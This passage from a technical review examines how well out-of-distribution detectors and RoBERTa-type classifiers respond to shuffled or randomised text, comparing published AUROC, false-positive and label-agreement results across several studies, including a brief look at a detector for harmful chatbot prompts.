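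Randomising the two test sets produced NCR/I, with 39,688 fake headlines from the familiar classes, and NCR/O, with 48,522 from the new classes. Every AUROC below compares one of the OOD sets with the intact in-domain headlines.

All eight detectors are post-hoc, which means that a company can add them to an existing classifier without retraining it or collecting OOD examples. The previous section described MSP, the energy score and nearest-neighbour distance. The other five work as follows:

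- ReAct caps unusually large activations inside the network, which can otherwise make the classifier overconfident on OOD text.
- KL-Matching stores the average label probabilities for each class and measures how far a new input's probabilities are from the closest of these profiles.
- GradNorm measures the size of the gradient in the classification layer, on the assumption that in-domain text produces a larger one.
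- DICE keeps only some of the network's weights, to remove irrelevant information from the output.
- ViM combines the network's internal features with its logits.

### What the detectors caught

The table gives average AUROC in percent. The last column is for 5,864 texts in nine foreign languages, all written in the Latin alphabet.

| Detector | New classes, intact (NC/O) | Familiar classes, randomised (NCR/I) | New classes, randomised (NCR/O) | Foreign languages |
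|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.2 | 59.0 | 80.5 | 95.1 |
| Energy score | 77.6 | 60.1 | 84.9 | 98.7 |
| ReAct | 77.5 | 60.0 | 84.7 | 98.7 |
| GradNorm | 77.2 | 60.5 | 85.0 | 97.8 |
| KL-Matching | 62.9 | 50.6 | 68.5 | 86.7 |
| DICE | 58.2 | 51.2 | 60.4 | 69.3 |
| ViM | 79.9 | 60.7 | 86.1 | 98.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.1 | 67.6 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

The randomised familiar headlines were the hardest set for every detector. Nearest neighbour did best on them, at 67.6%, and KL-Matching was almost exactly at chance. Training noise is unlikely to explain these differences, since the standard deviation across the five seeds was at most 1.4 points on any of the three headline sets.

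The appendix gives the false positive rate at 95% true positives, in percent. Lower is better.

| Detector | New classes, intact | Familiar classes, randomised | New classes, randomised | Foreign languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.3 | 91.3 | 75.2 | 29.3 |
| Energy score | 75.2 | 89.0 | 63.8 | 7.6 |
| ReAct | 75.3 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 7.6 |
| GradNorm | 75.9 | 88.8 | 63.7 | 12.9 |
| KL-Matching | 85.8 | 92.3 | 80.2 | 55.7 |
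| DICE | 95.2 | 96.3 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| ViM | 71.5 | 88.9 | 63.4 | 13.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 73.9 | 85.7 | 56.1 | 1.4 |

At this threshold, even the best detector would pass about 857 of every 1,000 randomised headlines from familiar classes. It would also pass 739 of every 1,000 real headlines from new classes. So the detectors were poor at recognising scrambled text, and they weren't good at detecting new classes either, which is what most companies would buy them for.

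The DICE results show why both tables are useful. Its AUROC on foreign text was 69.3%, clearly better than chance, yet at the 95% threshold it accepted essentially all of that text. This can happen when a small share of genuine headlines get extremely low scores, which forces the threshold down. KL-Matching and DICE were also weak on most of the benchmark's other datasets, so their results here are probably due more to general weakness than to any special difficulty with scrambled text.

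The headlines' short length doesn't explain the failure by itself. The film-review extracts in SST-2 are slightly shorter, averaging 9.5 words, yet nearest neighbour separated them from the headlines with an AUROC of 96.4%, and MSP did so with 84.2%. About ten words are evidently enough for these detectors to pick up a change of source and subject.

The detectors almost always scored grammatical foreign-language sentences as OOD, but usually accepted randomised English headlines from the right news category as in-distribution. This fits the idea that the scores depend heavily on vocabulary, but doesn't prove it, because the foreign texts also differ from the headlines in source, content and length. The foreign texts average 19 words.

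### The reported rise in confidence

Baran and colleagues report a rise in "confidence", which is a rise in detection performance on headlines from the new classes only. AUROC on these headlines rose for all eight detectors, including from 74.2% to 80.5% for MSP and from 80.1% to 88.7% for nearest neighbour.

The classifier's confidence in its labels seems to have moved the other way: it tended to fall a little on randomised text from the familiar classes, as it did for the new classes. An intact familiar headline had a higher top-label probability than a randomised one 59% of the time.

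The fall was too small to be of much use for the familiar classes. MSP still passed 91.3% of their randomised headlines at the 95% threshold. The paper doesn't give average label probabilities, so the classifier's confidence on these headlines is unknown.

### Does the classifier behave like a bag of words?

Baran and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models still tend to behave like bag-of-words models when they classify text. This is plausible, since classifying text by topic requires little information about word order, but the experiment is not well suited to testing it.

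Within-sentence shuffling would not change a bag-of-words classifier's input, so every score would stay the same and AUROC would be exactly 50%. Pooled-word randomisation does change the input, so the AUROC is harder to predict.

Suppose a classifier scores headlines for politics by adding up word weights of +3 for "Senate", +2 for "votes", +1 for "leaders" and 0 for "gather". The headlines "Senate votes" and "Leaders gather" score 5 and 1. Swapping their second words gives "Senate gather" and "Leaders votes", which both score 3. The average stays at 3 because pooling only moves words between headlines, but the scores are less spread out because strong and weak words mix more evenly.

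A simple bag-of-words classifier could therefore give randomised headlines about the same average score as real ones, with fewer extremes. If the scores were spread symmetrically around that average, AUROC would be about 50%. KL-Matching and DICE matched this, but five of the other detectors had AUROCs around 60%, and nearest neighbour had 67.6%. Something besides the total amount of category vocabulary must have affected the scores a little.

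That could be word order or the odd combinations of words. A classifier that ignores order can still learn that "climate" often appears with "summit" and rarely with "quarterback". The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations.

Nearest neighbour did best, possibly because the network's internal features reflect the disruption better than its logits do. ViM also uses those features but, at 60.7%, did no better than the energy score, so how a detector uses the features may matter as much as what they contain.

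Baran and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy only for intact text. The labels it gave the randomised headlines would also help. If it assigned most of them to the category their words came from, that would be much stronger evidence for the bag-of-words explanation.

The bag-of-words description seems roughly right for how the detectors behaved, but too strong as a claim about how the classifier works. The scores evidently depend a lot on category vocabulary, but how much the rest depends on word order is unknown.

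### Scrambled headlines against new subjects

It matters to a company whether a detector gives a higher anomaly score to a scrambled politics headline than to a real headline about an unfamiliar subject. Baran and colleagues compared each type of headline with intact in-domain text but did not compare the two directly. The published AUROCs allow a rough estimate of the difference between their scores.

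Suppose that the scores in all three groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that a group's average lies d standard deviations below the in-domain average. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This can be inverted to find how far each group lies from in-domain text. For nearest neighbour, d is about 1.20 for the new classes and 0.65 for the randomised familiar headlines. The gap between the two groups is therefore 0.55 standard deviations, and Φ(0.55 / √2) is about 0.65.

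If a new-class headline and a randomised familiar headline are picked at random, the detector should rate the new-class one as more foreign about 65% of the time. The same calculation gives 66% for MSP, and the eight detectors range from 57% (DICE) to 71% (ViM).

The false positive rates can be used to partly check the assumptions. For nearest neighbour, the equal-spread model predicts that 67% of new-class headlines and 84% of randomised familiar ones would pass at the 95% threshold. The reported figures are 74% and 86%, so the model is somewhat off, particularly for the new classes. If each group is given its own spread, chosen to match both its AUROC and its false positive rate, the estimate is still about 65%. The distributions could depart from normal in ways that can't be seen from these figures, so the estimate can't replace a direct comparison.

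This ordering suits a company that mainly wants to find articles on subjects its classifier can't label. But it looks wrong as a measure of distance from the training distribution, because a newspaper is far more likely to print a headline about a new subject than ten random words from its politics section.

### Why randomised headlines from new classes were easier to catch

The same normal model suggests that randomisation had very similar effects on headlines from familiar and new classes. The effects seem opposite at first because most randomised headlines from familiar classes passed the detectors, while randomisation made headlines from new classes easier to detect.

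The table shows how far randomisation lowered the average score, in standard deviations, for five of the detectors. These are estimates from the published AUROCs, assuming equal spreads.

| Detector | Fall for familiar classes | Fall for new classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Energy score | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| ViM | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| KL-Matching | 0.02 | 0.22 |

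For every detector except KL-Matching, shuffling the words lowered the scores of new-class and familiar headlines by a similar amount. The new-class headlines already had low scores, so the drop took more of them below the threshold. The familiar headlines started much higher, and most stayed above it.

This suggests a shared cause, though the data don't show what it is. Broken grammar may lower the score by a modest amount whatever the subject, or the mixture of words from unrelated stories may do so. Randomisation also breaks up names and fixed phrases such as "Supreme Court", which may give the classifier more information than their separate words do.

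A different hypothesis applies only to the new classes. If a headline about schools happens to contain "Senate", "budget" and "vote", the classifier might confidently label it politics. Pooling would scatter those words across several headlines about schools, and none of them would look as much like politics. But in a politics pool, most of the scattered words would still be typical of politics. This could explain why KL-Matching's scores fell only for the new classes, but it doesn't explain the similar falls for the other detectors.

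If the scores still fell by a third of a standard deviation after within-sentence shuffling, mixed subjects couldn't be the reason.

### How far the result extends

If detectors pass headlines that have lost both their original word order and their original combinations of words, most of them probably also pass ordinary shuffled headlines, which have lost only their order. But the second result doesn't necessarily follow from the first. Pooling can replace an ambiguous headline with one full of typical category words, which might raise its score, whereas shuffling the ambiguous headline would leave it with the same weak vocabulary.

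Baran and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only RoBERTa and only classification. The texts here also came from a single news source and were about ten words long. Each detector ran with the settings recommended in its original paper, without tuning, which may have put some detectors at a disadvantage. The nearest-neighbour detector used features from the fine-tuned network. Chen and colleagues found that pretrained features were much better at detecting background shifts, so those features might give a different result on randomised text.

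Results can vary a lot between similar experiments. For a classifier trained on SST-2 and tested against Yelp reviews, Baran and colleagues report an AUROC of 75.7% for MSP, while Arora and colleagues reported 57.5% with the same architecture and datasets. The two groups prepared their data and trained their models separately, and it isn't clear which difference matters. The 18-point gap is nearly three times the improvement that randomising the new-class headlines produced for MSP. The ranking of the four headline sets within this benchmark is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

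The benchmark also did not include a perplexity detector. All eight methods use a classifier's outputs, gradients or features, so the results do not show how a language model would score the same headlines.

### Have newer detectors faced the same test?

Two detectors from 2026 report much better results on ordinary OOD text, but neither paper includes scrambled text among its experiments.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in detectors that average the features of all the tokens in a text. Averaging can hide unusual tokens. In the paper's toy example, each normal text has one token at the point (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while each OOD text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are close to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't distinguish the two kinds of text.

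AP-OOD uses a weighted average instead and learns which directions in the feature space to emphasise. If zₛ is the feature vector of token s and w is a learned direction, the token's weight is proportional to exp(β w·zₛ). Setting β to zero makes all the weights equal, which gives the plain average. The detector computes a weighted average for each of many directions and measures how far each result lies from the corresponding value for the training data.

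The change made a large difference when the underlying model was a news summariser. Average AUROC across four OOD sources was 84.1% with β at zero and 99.0% at β = 0.25. The next table compares AP-OOD with two older methods on three tasks, again using average AUROC in percent. In the first two rows, perplexity is calculated on the model's own summary or translation, while the other detectors use features of the input.

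| Underlying model | AP-OOD | Nearest neighbour | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summariser | 98.9 | 80.4 | 63.8 |
| English-to-French translator | 74.8 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| Pythia-160M, a small general language model | 86.7 | 65.3 | 77.6 |

Ordinary OOD text remains difficult to detect in some settings. At the 95% threshold, only 4.7% of OOD texts passed for the summariser, but 75.3% passed for the translator. Nearest neighbour was the best detector on the randomised headlines but had the lowest average of the five methods on Pythia-160M, so its lead on one benchmark doesn't carry over to every task.

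AP-OOD's attention to individual tokens doesn't guarantee that it responds to word order. It takes a weighted average of the tokens' features, which doesn't depend on their order, so its score would stay the same if shuffling a sentence left every token's features unchanged. Any response to order has to come from the underlying network, whose features for a token depend on the surrounding words. AP-OOD might do well on scrambled text if shuffling makes a few tokens' features very unusual, but Hofmann and colleagues didn't test this. They note more generally that "a large portion of plausible OOD inputs remains untested".

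*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies OOD detection to chatbot safety. Its detector learns from about 40,000 harmless prompts and flags prompts that look unlike them. Three text encoders each turn a prompt into a list of numbers, and the detector examines the prompt's position relative to its neighbours in each encoder's space.

Most of the OOD text in these experiments is toxic or harmful, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for new subjects. On six collections of toxic comments and hate speech, two versions of the detector had AUROCs between 92% and 99%. An ordinary nearest-neighbour detector scored between 77% and 84% on them. The paper's false positive rate, which was as low as 2.0%, is the share of harmless prompts flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones. This differs from the definition used for the headlines.

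This success depends partly on having many test prompts available at once. Two of the four neighbourhood measures for a prompt use the other prompts in the test set, an advantage the eight headline detectors didn't have. In a separate experiment, removing those two measures raised the false positive rate from below 2% to between 21% and 35%. A company that has to judge each document as it arrives might get rates closer to the higher figures.

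The detector also does poorly when harmless and harmful text overlap. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on pairs of chatbot responses, treating the response people preferred in each pair as in-domain. Many of the preferred responses contained profanity, and some pairs differed by only a word. No method did much better than chance. When the in-domain text was mathematics and the OOD text was philosophy, literature or cooking, nearly every method did extremely well, but such large changes of subject usually bring large changes of vocabulary.

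Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts can be detected because they must depart from the statistical patterns of normal language. They prove that their measures can distinguish two groups of texts under certain conditions, but the proofs concern the groups' positions in the encoders' spaces. If an encoder puts a scrambled prompt close to ordinary ones, the measures have little to detect. Shuffling the words of harmless prompts would test this directly, because the shuffled prompts would be very unusual as language but contain no harmful vocabulary.

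## Classifier confidence on scrambled sentences

The headline benchmark did not report label confidence on shuffled sentences, but four groups measured it in 2020 and 2021. Their classifiers usually gave a shuffled sentence the same label as the intact one, with slightly less confidence. The networks are small and old by 2026 standards, but the headline detectors computed their scores from the same kind of network.

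### How far confidence falls

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on five datasets, then damaged the validation inputs in nine ways. Shuffling, sorting and reversing change only word order. Another transformation replaces one text of a pair with an alphabetically sorted copy of the other. Four more use the network's gradients to estimate which tokens matter most to the prediction. Three of these delete the least important half of the tokens, replace it with random tokens, or replace it with an important token. The fourth replaces one text of a pair with a single important token from the other. The ninth transformation passes the text through a translation system trained on too little data, which produces ungrammatical strings of phrases typical of one label.

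The researchers recorded average confidence and agreement, which is the share of inputs that keep their predicted label after shuffling. The table gives both as percentages. QQP and MRPC are datasets of text pairs, and the classifier has to decide whether the texts in each pair are paraphrases.

| Dataset | Agreement after shuffling | Confidence, intact | Confidence, shuffled | Confidence, all transformations |
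|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 79.4 | 98.27 | 94.94 | 94.63 |
| SNLI | 81.1 | 98.38 | 92.53 | 92.46 |
| QQP | 88.4 | 98.89 | 98.77 | 98.78 |
| MRPC | 80.4 | 98.40 | 97.67 | 97.77 |
| SST-2 | 84.8 | 99.75 | 99.17 | 99.13 |

Random labels would agree with the originals about a third of the time on MNLI and SNLI, which have three labels, and half the time on the others. Actual agreement was far higher, although crowd workers judged 94% of the shuffled sentences incomprehensible.

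Shuffling lowered average confidence on all five datasets, by nearly six points on SNLI but only about a tenth of a point on QQP. Confidence could still rise on individual examples. RoBERTa's probability for "entailment" rose from 99.48% to 99.60% after shuffling the hypothesis "There is no clear beginning and end, it's a continuous cycle".

On QQP, some of the harsher transformations raised even the average confidence. When random tokens replaced half of one question, it was 99.56%, higher than on intact pairs, although 30% of the predicted labels had changed. The classifier probably labeled most of the garbled pairs as non-duplicates. Those labels are sensible, but the high confidence gives an MSP detector no basis for flagging the pairs.

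Detection can be good or bad when average confidence falls only slightly, because AUROC depends on how much the scores of the original and shuffled sentences overlap. Shuffling lowered average confidence on SST-2 by 0.58 percentage points. If every sentence had dropped from 99.75% to 99.17%, an MSP detector would have separated the shuffled sentences from the originals perfectly. If 2% of the shuffled sentences had lost 29 points and the rest had kept their scores, the average would have fallen by the same amount, but AUROC would have been about 51%.

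One test in the paper comes close to measuring detection. The researchers flagged every input whose top probability fell below a cutoff, set so that accuracy on held-out intact text dropped by no more than three points. On an even mix of the transformations, this caught 58% of the damaged inputs for MNLI, 36% for SST-2 and 29% for QQP. In the previous section, MSP caught only about 9% of the randomised headlines from familiar classes, though probably at a threshold that rejected fewer intact inputs.

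### Why better calibration did not help

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. RoBERTa was overconfident on intact MNLI text, averaging 98% confidence and 87% accuracy. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard corrections to find out whether a better-calibrated classifier would also respond better to nonsense. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on intact text, and agreement is in percent.

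| Correction | Calibration error | Agreement, reordered words | Agreement, gradient-based changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 82.4 | 60.7 |
| Label smoothing | 0.06 | 81.9 | 59.5 |
| Focal loss | 0.05 | 80.4 | 60.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.09 | 81.5 | 59.2 |

All three reduced the calibration error, but agreement hardly moved.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, here 3.21, before converting the logits into probabilities. Suppose a shuffled hypothesis has logits of 8, 3 and 2. Scaling lowers its top probability from 0.99 to 0.73 but doesn't change which logit is largest, so the label stays the same. Temperature scaling therefore can't change agreement, and the small difference in the table must come from something else, such as a new random shuffle.

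Temperature scaling can't do much to improve a maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector, because it lowers confidence on intact sentences as well as shuffled ones, and detection depends on how the inputs rank by confidence. Scaling doesn't change the ranking when there are two labels, so AUROC stays the same, but some inputs can change order when there are three or more.

Label smoothing and focal loss are applied during training. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct label and divides the rest between the other labels. With the setting used here, the target on a three-label task drops from 100% to about 93%. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right. It multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, so an example with p = 0.9 counts 1% as much as usual.

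Both methods lower the classifier's confidence on intact sentences, but neither trains it on scrambled ones. If "never" usually appears with the contradiction label in the training data, a classifier trained with label smoothing can still rely on that word, wherever it appears in the sentence.

The paper reports only agreement for the recalibrated classifiers, not their confidence on scrambled text. The experiment therefore shows that calibration left the labels mostly unchanged, but not whether label smoothing or focal loss would improve a detector, since either could widen the gap in confidence without changing any labels.

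### Larger networks and other kinds of pretraining

If anything, larger networks were slightly less sensitive to word order. On shuffled MNLI hypotheses, agreement rose from 76.9% for BERT-base to 78.2% for BERT-large, and from 79.4% for RoBERTa-base to 81.9% for RoBERTa-large. The large versions have about three times as many parameters. Average confidence was between 94% and 95% for all four.

Different pretraining tasks made little difference either. Gupta and colleagues compared networks pretrained to fill in hidden words, spot replaced words, or recognise or restore the order of sentences. They also tested two versions of ESIM, an older design that processes words in sequence and so might be expected to depend more on word order. Across all eleven networks, agreement on reordered text was between 74% and 83%, with the two ESIM versions at the bottom of that range.

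The words alone evidently predict the labels well on these datasets, since classifiers trained only on shuffled sentences did nearly as well on intact text as ordinary classifiers did.

### The best of a hundred shuffles

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) gave RoBERTa-large 100 different shuffles of each MNLI example. The model labeled at least one shuffle correctly for 98.7% of the examples. Its accuracy on the intact examples was 90.6%.

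Permutation acceptance is based on the share of each example's shuffles that the classifier labels correctly. Ωₓ is the percentage of examples for which this share exceeds a threshold x. The 98.7% figure uses a threshold so low that one correctly labeled shuffle in 100 is enough.

A best-of-100 figure makes word order seem much less important than it is. A classifier that guessed at random among three labels would fail on all 100 shuffles with probability (2/3)¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. It would therefore score about 100%, higher than RoBERTa, despite being maximally uncertain. Even a classifier with a 5% chance of success on each shuffle would succeed at least once for 99.4% of examples. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the figure approaches 100% as the number of shuffles grows. Picking out the successful shuffle also requires knowing the correct label.

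Their other figures are more informative. When RoBERTa-large had labelled the intact example correctly, it also labelled an average of 70.7% of its shuffles correctly. Across all examples, including those it had originally got wrong, it labelled a random shuffle correctly about 67% of the time, which is twice the rate of guessing but almost 24 points below its accuracy on intact text. A stricter version of the measure counts an example only if more than a third of its shuffles receive the correct label. RoBERTa-large scored 79.4% on this version, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

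Word order mattered more here than in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, where the same kind of network kept 81.9% of its labels, most likely because Sinha and colleagues shuffled the premise as well as the hypothesis. They also moved every word from its original position and left out about a third of the dataset, the examples containing a sentence of fewer than six tokens. When they shuffled only the hypothesis, more of the shuffles received the correct label.

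RoBERTa-large mislabelled some intact examples but correctly labelled at least one shuffled version of each. A pure bag-of-words classifier can't do this, because shuffling doesn't change its input. These changes therefore show that the network's output depends to some extent on word order, which counts against describing it as a bag of words.

When shuffling flipped an example from a wrong label to the correct one, on average only 38.3% of that example's shuffles received the correct label, not far above the third expected from guessing. These flips therefore don't show that the network understood the scrambled version better. Many of the original errors may have been close calls that almost any change to the input could reverse.

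The paper also measured the entropy of the label probabilities, which is low when one label has nearly all the probability. On MNLI and SNLI, RoBERTa and similar networks had low entropy, meaning they were confident, while older recurrent and convolutional networks were less confident. But the measurement covered only shuffles that the networks labeled correctly. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so it probably overstates confidence on shuffled text.

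### Which tasks depend on word order

Pham and colleagues compared six two-label tasks, using only sentences that the classifiers had labelled correctly. The table gives averages for classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Random guessing would match the original label 50% of the time.

| Task | Question for the classifier | Labels kept after shuffling | Confidence, intact | Confidence, shuffled |
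|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatically acceptable? | 50.7% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 75.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| SST-2 | Is the review positive? | 84.0% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| QNLI | Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

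CoLA is the exception because its labels depend on grammar. On the other tasks, individual words or matches between words provide much of the answer. In "The film's performances are thrilling", the decisive word is "thrilling", and a RoBERTa classifier gave each of three shuffled versions a 1.00 probability of being positive. For pairs of texts, the researchers found parts of the network that link similar words across the two texts, regardless of their position.

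They also estimated how much each word contributed to the predicted label by hiding words and recording the change in confidence. Shuffling the surrounding words barely altered these contributions on four tasks but reduced them on CoLA and RTE. The estimate used only sentences that kept their label through five shuffles, so it leaves out the cases where order mattered most.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found a similar pattern in ModernBERT, a 2025 network of the same type. Shuffling reduced its score on CoLA from 58.9 to 2.8, where zero is chance. On STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are, its correlation with human ratings fell only from 89.2 to 81.7.

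In *ShufText*, Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021) compared four classifiers on SST-2 and on TREC-6, a task that sorts questions into six classes by the kind of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number. They shuffled only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. All figures are in percent.

| Classifier | SST-2, intact accuracy | SST-2, labels kept | TREC-6, intact accuracy | TREC-6, labels kept |
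|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 79.5 | 93.3 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| LSTM | 80.3 | 92.2 | 82.6 | 94.2 |
| ULMFiT | 85.8 | 83.4 | 93.0 | 71.2 |
| BERT | 92.5 | 83.0 | 95.0 | 66.5 |

The convolutional network and the LSTM learned the tasks from scratch, while ULMFiT and BERT were pretrained. The pretrained classifiers were more accurate on intact text but kept fewer labels on shuffled text, plausibly because some of their accuracy came from using word order. The LSTM kept over 90% of its labels on both tasks, even though it processes words strictly in sequence.

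BERT kept fewer labels on TREC-6 than on SST-2, perhaps because the class of a question can depend on which noun goes with "what". It still kept 66.5%, far more than the 17% or so expected from guessing among six classes. The median probability on shuffled text was above 0.85 in most cases, and ULMFiT's confidence fell most.

The TREC-6 figures are not very stable. When Taware and colleagues later retrained the classifiers with an extra class of Wikipedia sentences, BERT kept 86.6% of its TREC-6 labels, 20 points more than before, while the LSTM kept 72.6%, 22 points fewer. They concluded that the extra class made no difference to shuffled sentences, but such large changes in opposite directions suggest that the results depend heavily on the training run. The test set also has only 500 questions. The SST-2 result is more secure, since three groups found that BERT-type classifiers kept 83%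 to 85% of their labels.

### Label agreement and detection

Agreement compares the classifier's labels for the intact and scrambled versions of a sentence. A detector in use receives only the scrambled version, and MSP measures how confident the classifier is about it. Agreement therefore doesn't determine how well MSP detects scrambled sentences, and even perfect agreement is compatible with perfect detection.

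Sinha and colleagues described three hypothetical classifiers. The first labels every scrambled example "neutral", the second treats all labels as equally likely, and the third ignores word order. The table shows how each would perform with three equally common labels, assuming that the first is as confident on scrambled text as on intact text.

| Response to scrambled text | Agreement | Best of 100 shuffles | AUROC of an MSP detector |
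|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral", with high confidence | about 33% | about 33% | about 50% |
| All labels equally likely | about 33% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Same output as for the intact text | 100% | same as ordinary accuracy | 50% |

Two of these classifiers have the same low agreement, but an MSP detector would fail with one and work perfectly with the other. The best-of-100 score looks worst for the classifier with which the detector works best.

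CoLA is a real example close to the "neutral" case. The classifiers rightly labelled nearly every shuffled sentence ungrammatical. But their average confidence rose from 0.93 to 0.95, so a detector using MSP would probably accept most of those sentences as in-domain. Agreement was at chance level, and detection would have been poor anyway.

High agreement between a classifier's labels for original and shuffled sentences doesn't guarantee a poor detector. The label stays the same as long as the same logit is largest, even if its lead over the next-largest logit shrinks from six to one. Agreement is even weaker evidence about detectors that use internal features, because those features can change without affecting the label.

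Agreement is more useful for estimating the harm when a detector misses a scrambled sentence. If the original label still applies and the classifier keeps it 84% of the time, most missed sentences will still be labeled correctly. If agreement is 50% on a two-label task, the classifier does no better than random guessing on the missed sentences.

### Repetitions on large language models

No one appears to have repeated the full set of measurements (agreement and average confidence before and after shuffling) on the large language models of 2025 and 2026. The closest is Schmaltz's film-review experiment, in which shuffling hardly reduced the share of high-confidence answers.

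There is better evidence on accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis asked several language models to label MNLI examples with the words of both sentences shuffled. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = 100 × (shuffled accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

R is 100 if shuffling has no effect and 0 if accuracy falls to chance. The test was also run on ANLI, a set of similar examples that people wrote to fool strong models.

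| Model | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46 | 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 52 | 2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 32 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42 | 21 |

For Qwen3.8-27B, an R of 46 means that accuracy on MNLI fell from 89% to about 59%. The figures from Sinha and colleagues imply an R of about 59 for RoBERTa-large in 2021, so the newer models seem to depend somewhat more on word order. The comparison is rough, because RoBERTa was trained on MNLI and tested without short sentences.

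The difference between the two datasets is larger than most of the differences between models. MNLI contains many giveaway words, such as negations in contradictory hypotheses, and these words survive shuffling. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis labelled 54% of MNLI examples correctly. OLMo 3 32B lost about ten points less from shuffling on the examples this classifier got right than on the rest. High agreement on MNLI therefore partly reflects how people wrote the dataset.

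Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found that damaged input can push a language model towards a single answer, though they removed all the nouns rather than shuffling the words. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer on 87% of MNLI examples, up from 52%. R was 22 when calculated from raw accuracy, but 49 after correcting for the preferred answer. If shuffling has a similar effect, raw agreement would fall even where the model still had much of the information it needed.

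A language model might also keep its answer because it can work out the original word order. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) raises this possibility. The study shuffled all the words in two facts that a model needed to answer a question, and performance barely changed. The model would then still be using word order, which it had reconstructed.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested reasoning models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by giving them chains of reasoning with the words in random order. The models scored between 62% and 90% with the shuffled words, but at most 2.7% when random words of similar frequency replaced the originals. But a chain of reasoning often states the answer, so a model may only need to find the right number among the shuffled words.

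Internal features seem to respond more strongly to scrambling. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models by how far they agree on which sentences are similar. The alignment score was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences. The effect of scrambling grew with depth through the middle of the network. In the first layer, scrambled sentences aligned nearly as well as intact ones, and better than paraphrases. A detector using middle-layer features might therefore catch scrambled text that a first-layer detector would miss, though the paper did not test any detectors.

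## How much meaning survives scrambling

Shuffled sentences can test whether a detector recognises nonsense only if they are nonsense. If a reader can still work out what a shuffled sentence meant, a detector that accepts it might have recovered the meaning rather than failed to detect the shuffling. Evidence on how much meaning survives comes from people who read scrambled sentences, models trained on them, and attempts to restore the original word order.

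### What people make of scrambled sentences

Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 900 damaged sentences, 100 from each of their nine transformations, along with 900 intact ones. Three workers judged each sentence. By majority vote, they called 94.2% of the shuffled sentences invalid, compared with 7.8% of the intact ones.

Workers were instructed to mark a sentence invalid only if it was both unnatural and incomprehensible. But a sentence can be unnatural and still make sense. Most readers would understand "Airport snow closes Denver", for example. Workers had no separate option for such sentences, and they earned five cents per batch of five, so they had little reason to puzzle over one.

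The workers' judgements are good evidence that scrambled sentences look wrong, but much weaker evidence that their meaning is gone. Reversed sentences show this best. Workers called 95.6% of them invalid, yet anyone who notices the reversal can recover the original exactly by reading the words from right to left.

A second experiment tested recovery more directly by asking workers to label damaged examples while "reconstructing the inputs to the best of their abilities". Their accuracy on damaged text was close to guessing in both datasets. They got 35% right on MNLI, the three-label inference task, compared with 77% for intact examples. On the film-review extracts in SST-2, they got 49% right, compared with 83%.

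These averages cover all nine transformations, but only shuffling, sorting and reversing keep all of a sentence's words. The other six delete words, replace them or substitute a different text. If workers were guessing on those six, their MNLI average on the other three would be about 38%, which is still low.

The film-review result probably doesn't show the limit of what readers can do. A word like "thrilling" still conveys sentiment after a shuffle, and BERT-type classifiers gave 83% to 85% of reviews the same label after shuffling. The workers were also 11 points less accurate than RoBERTa on intact reviews, and they may have given up on the shuffled ones.

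Sinha and colleagues gave 200 inference pairs, with both sentences shuffled, to two experts in the task, one of them a linguist. One expert labelled 58.1% correctly and the other 37.8%, each with a margin of error of about seven points. Only the first score was clearly better than guessing. The large gap suggests that patience or skill at word puzzles matters a lot, so the higher score is the better guide to how much information the words still hold.

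The paper's finding that the experts did much worse than RoBERTa comes from an unfair comparison. The researchers had chosen only shuffles that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its score was guaranteed to be 100%. RoBERTa had also mislabelled half of the pairs when they were intact, and those pairs were probably harder. On the pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly when intact, the better expert scored 64.9%. RoBERTa averaged 70.7% on random shuffles of such pairs, which is within the expert's margin of error.

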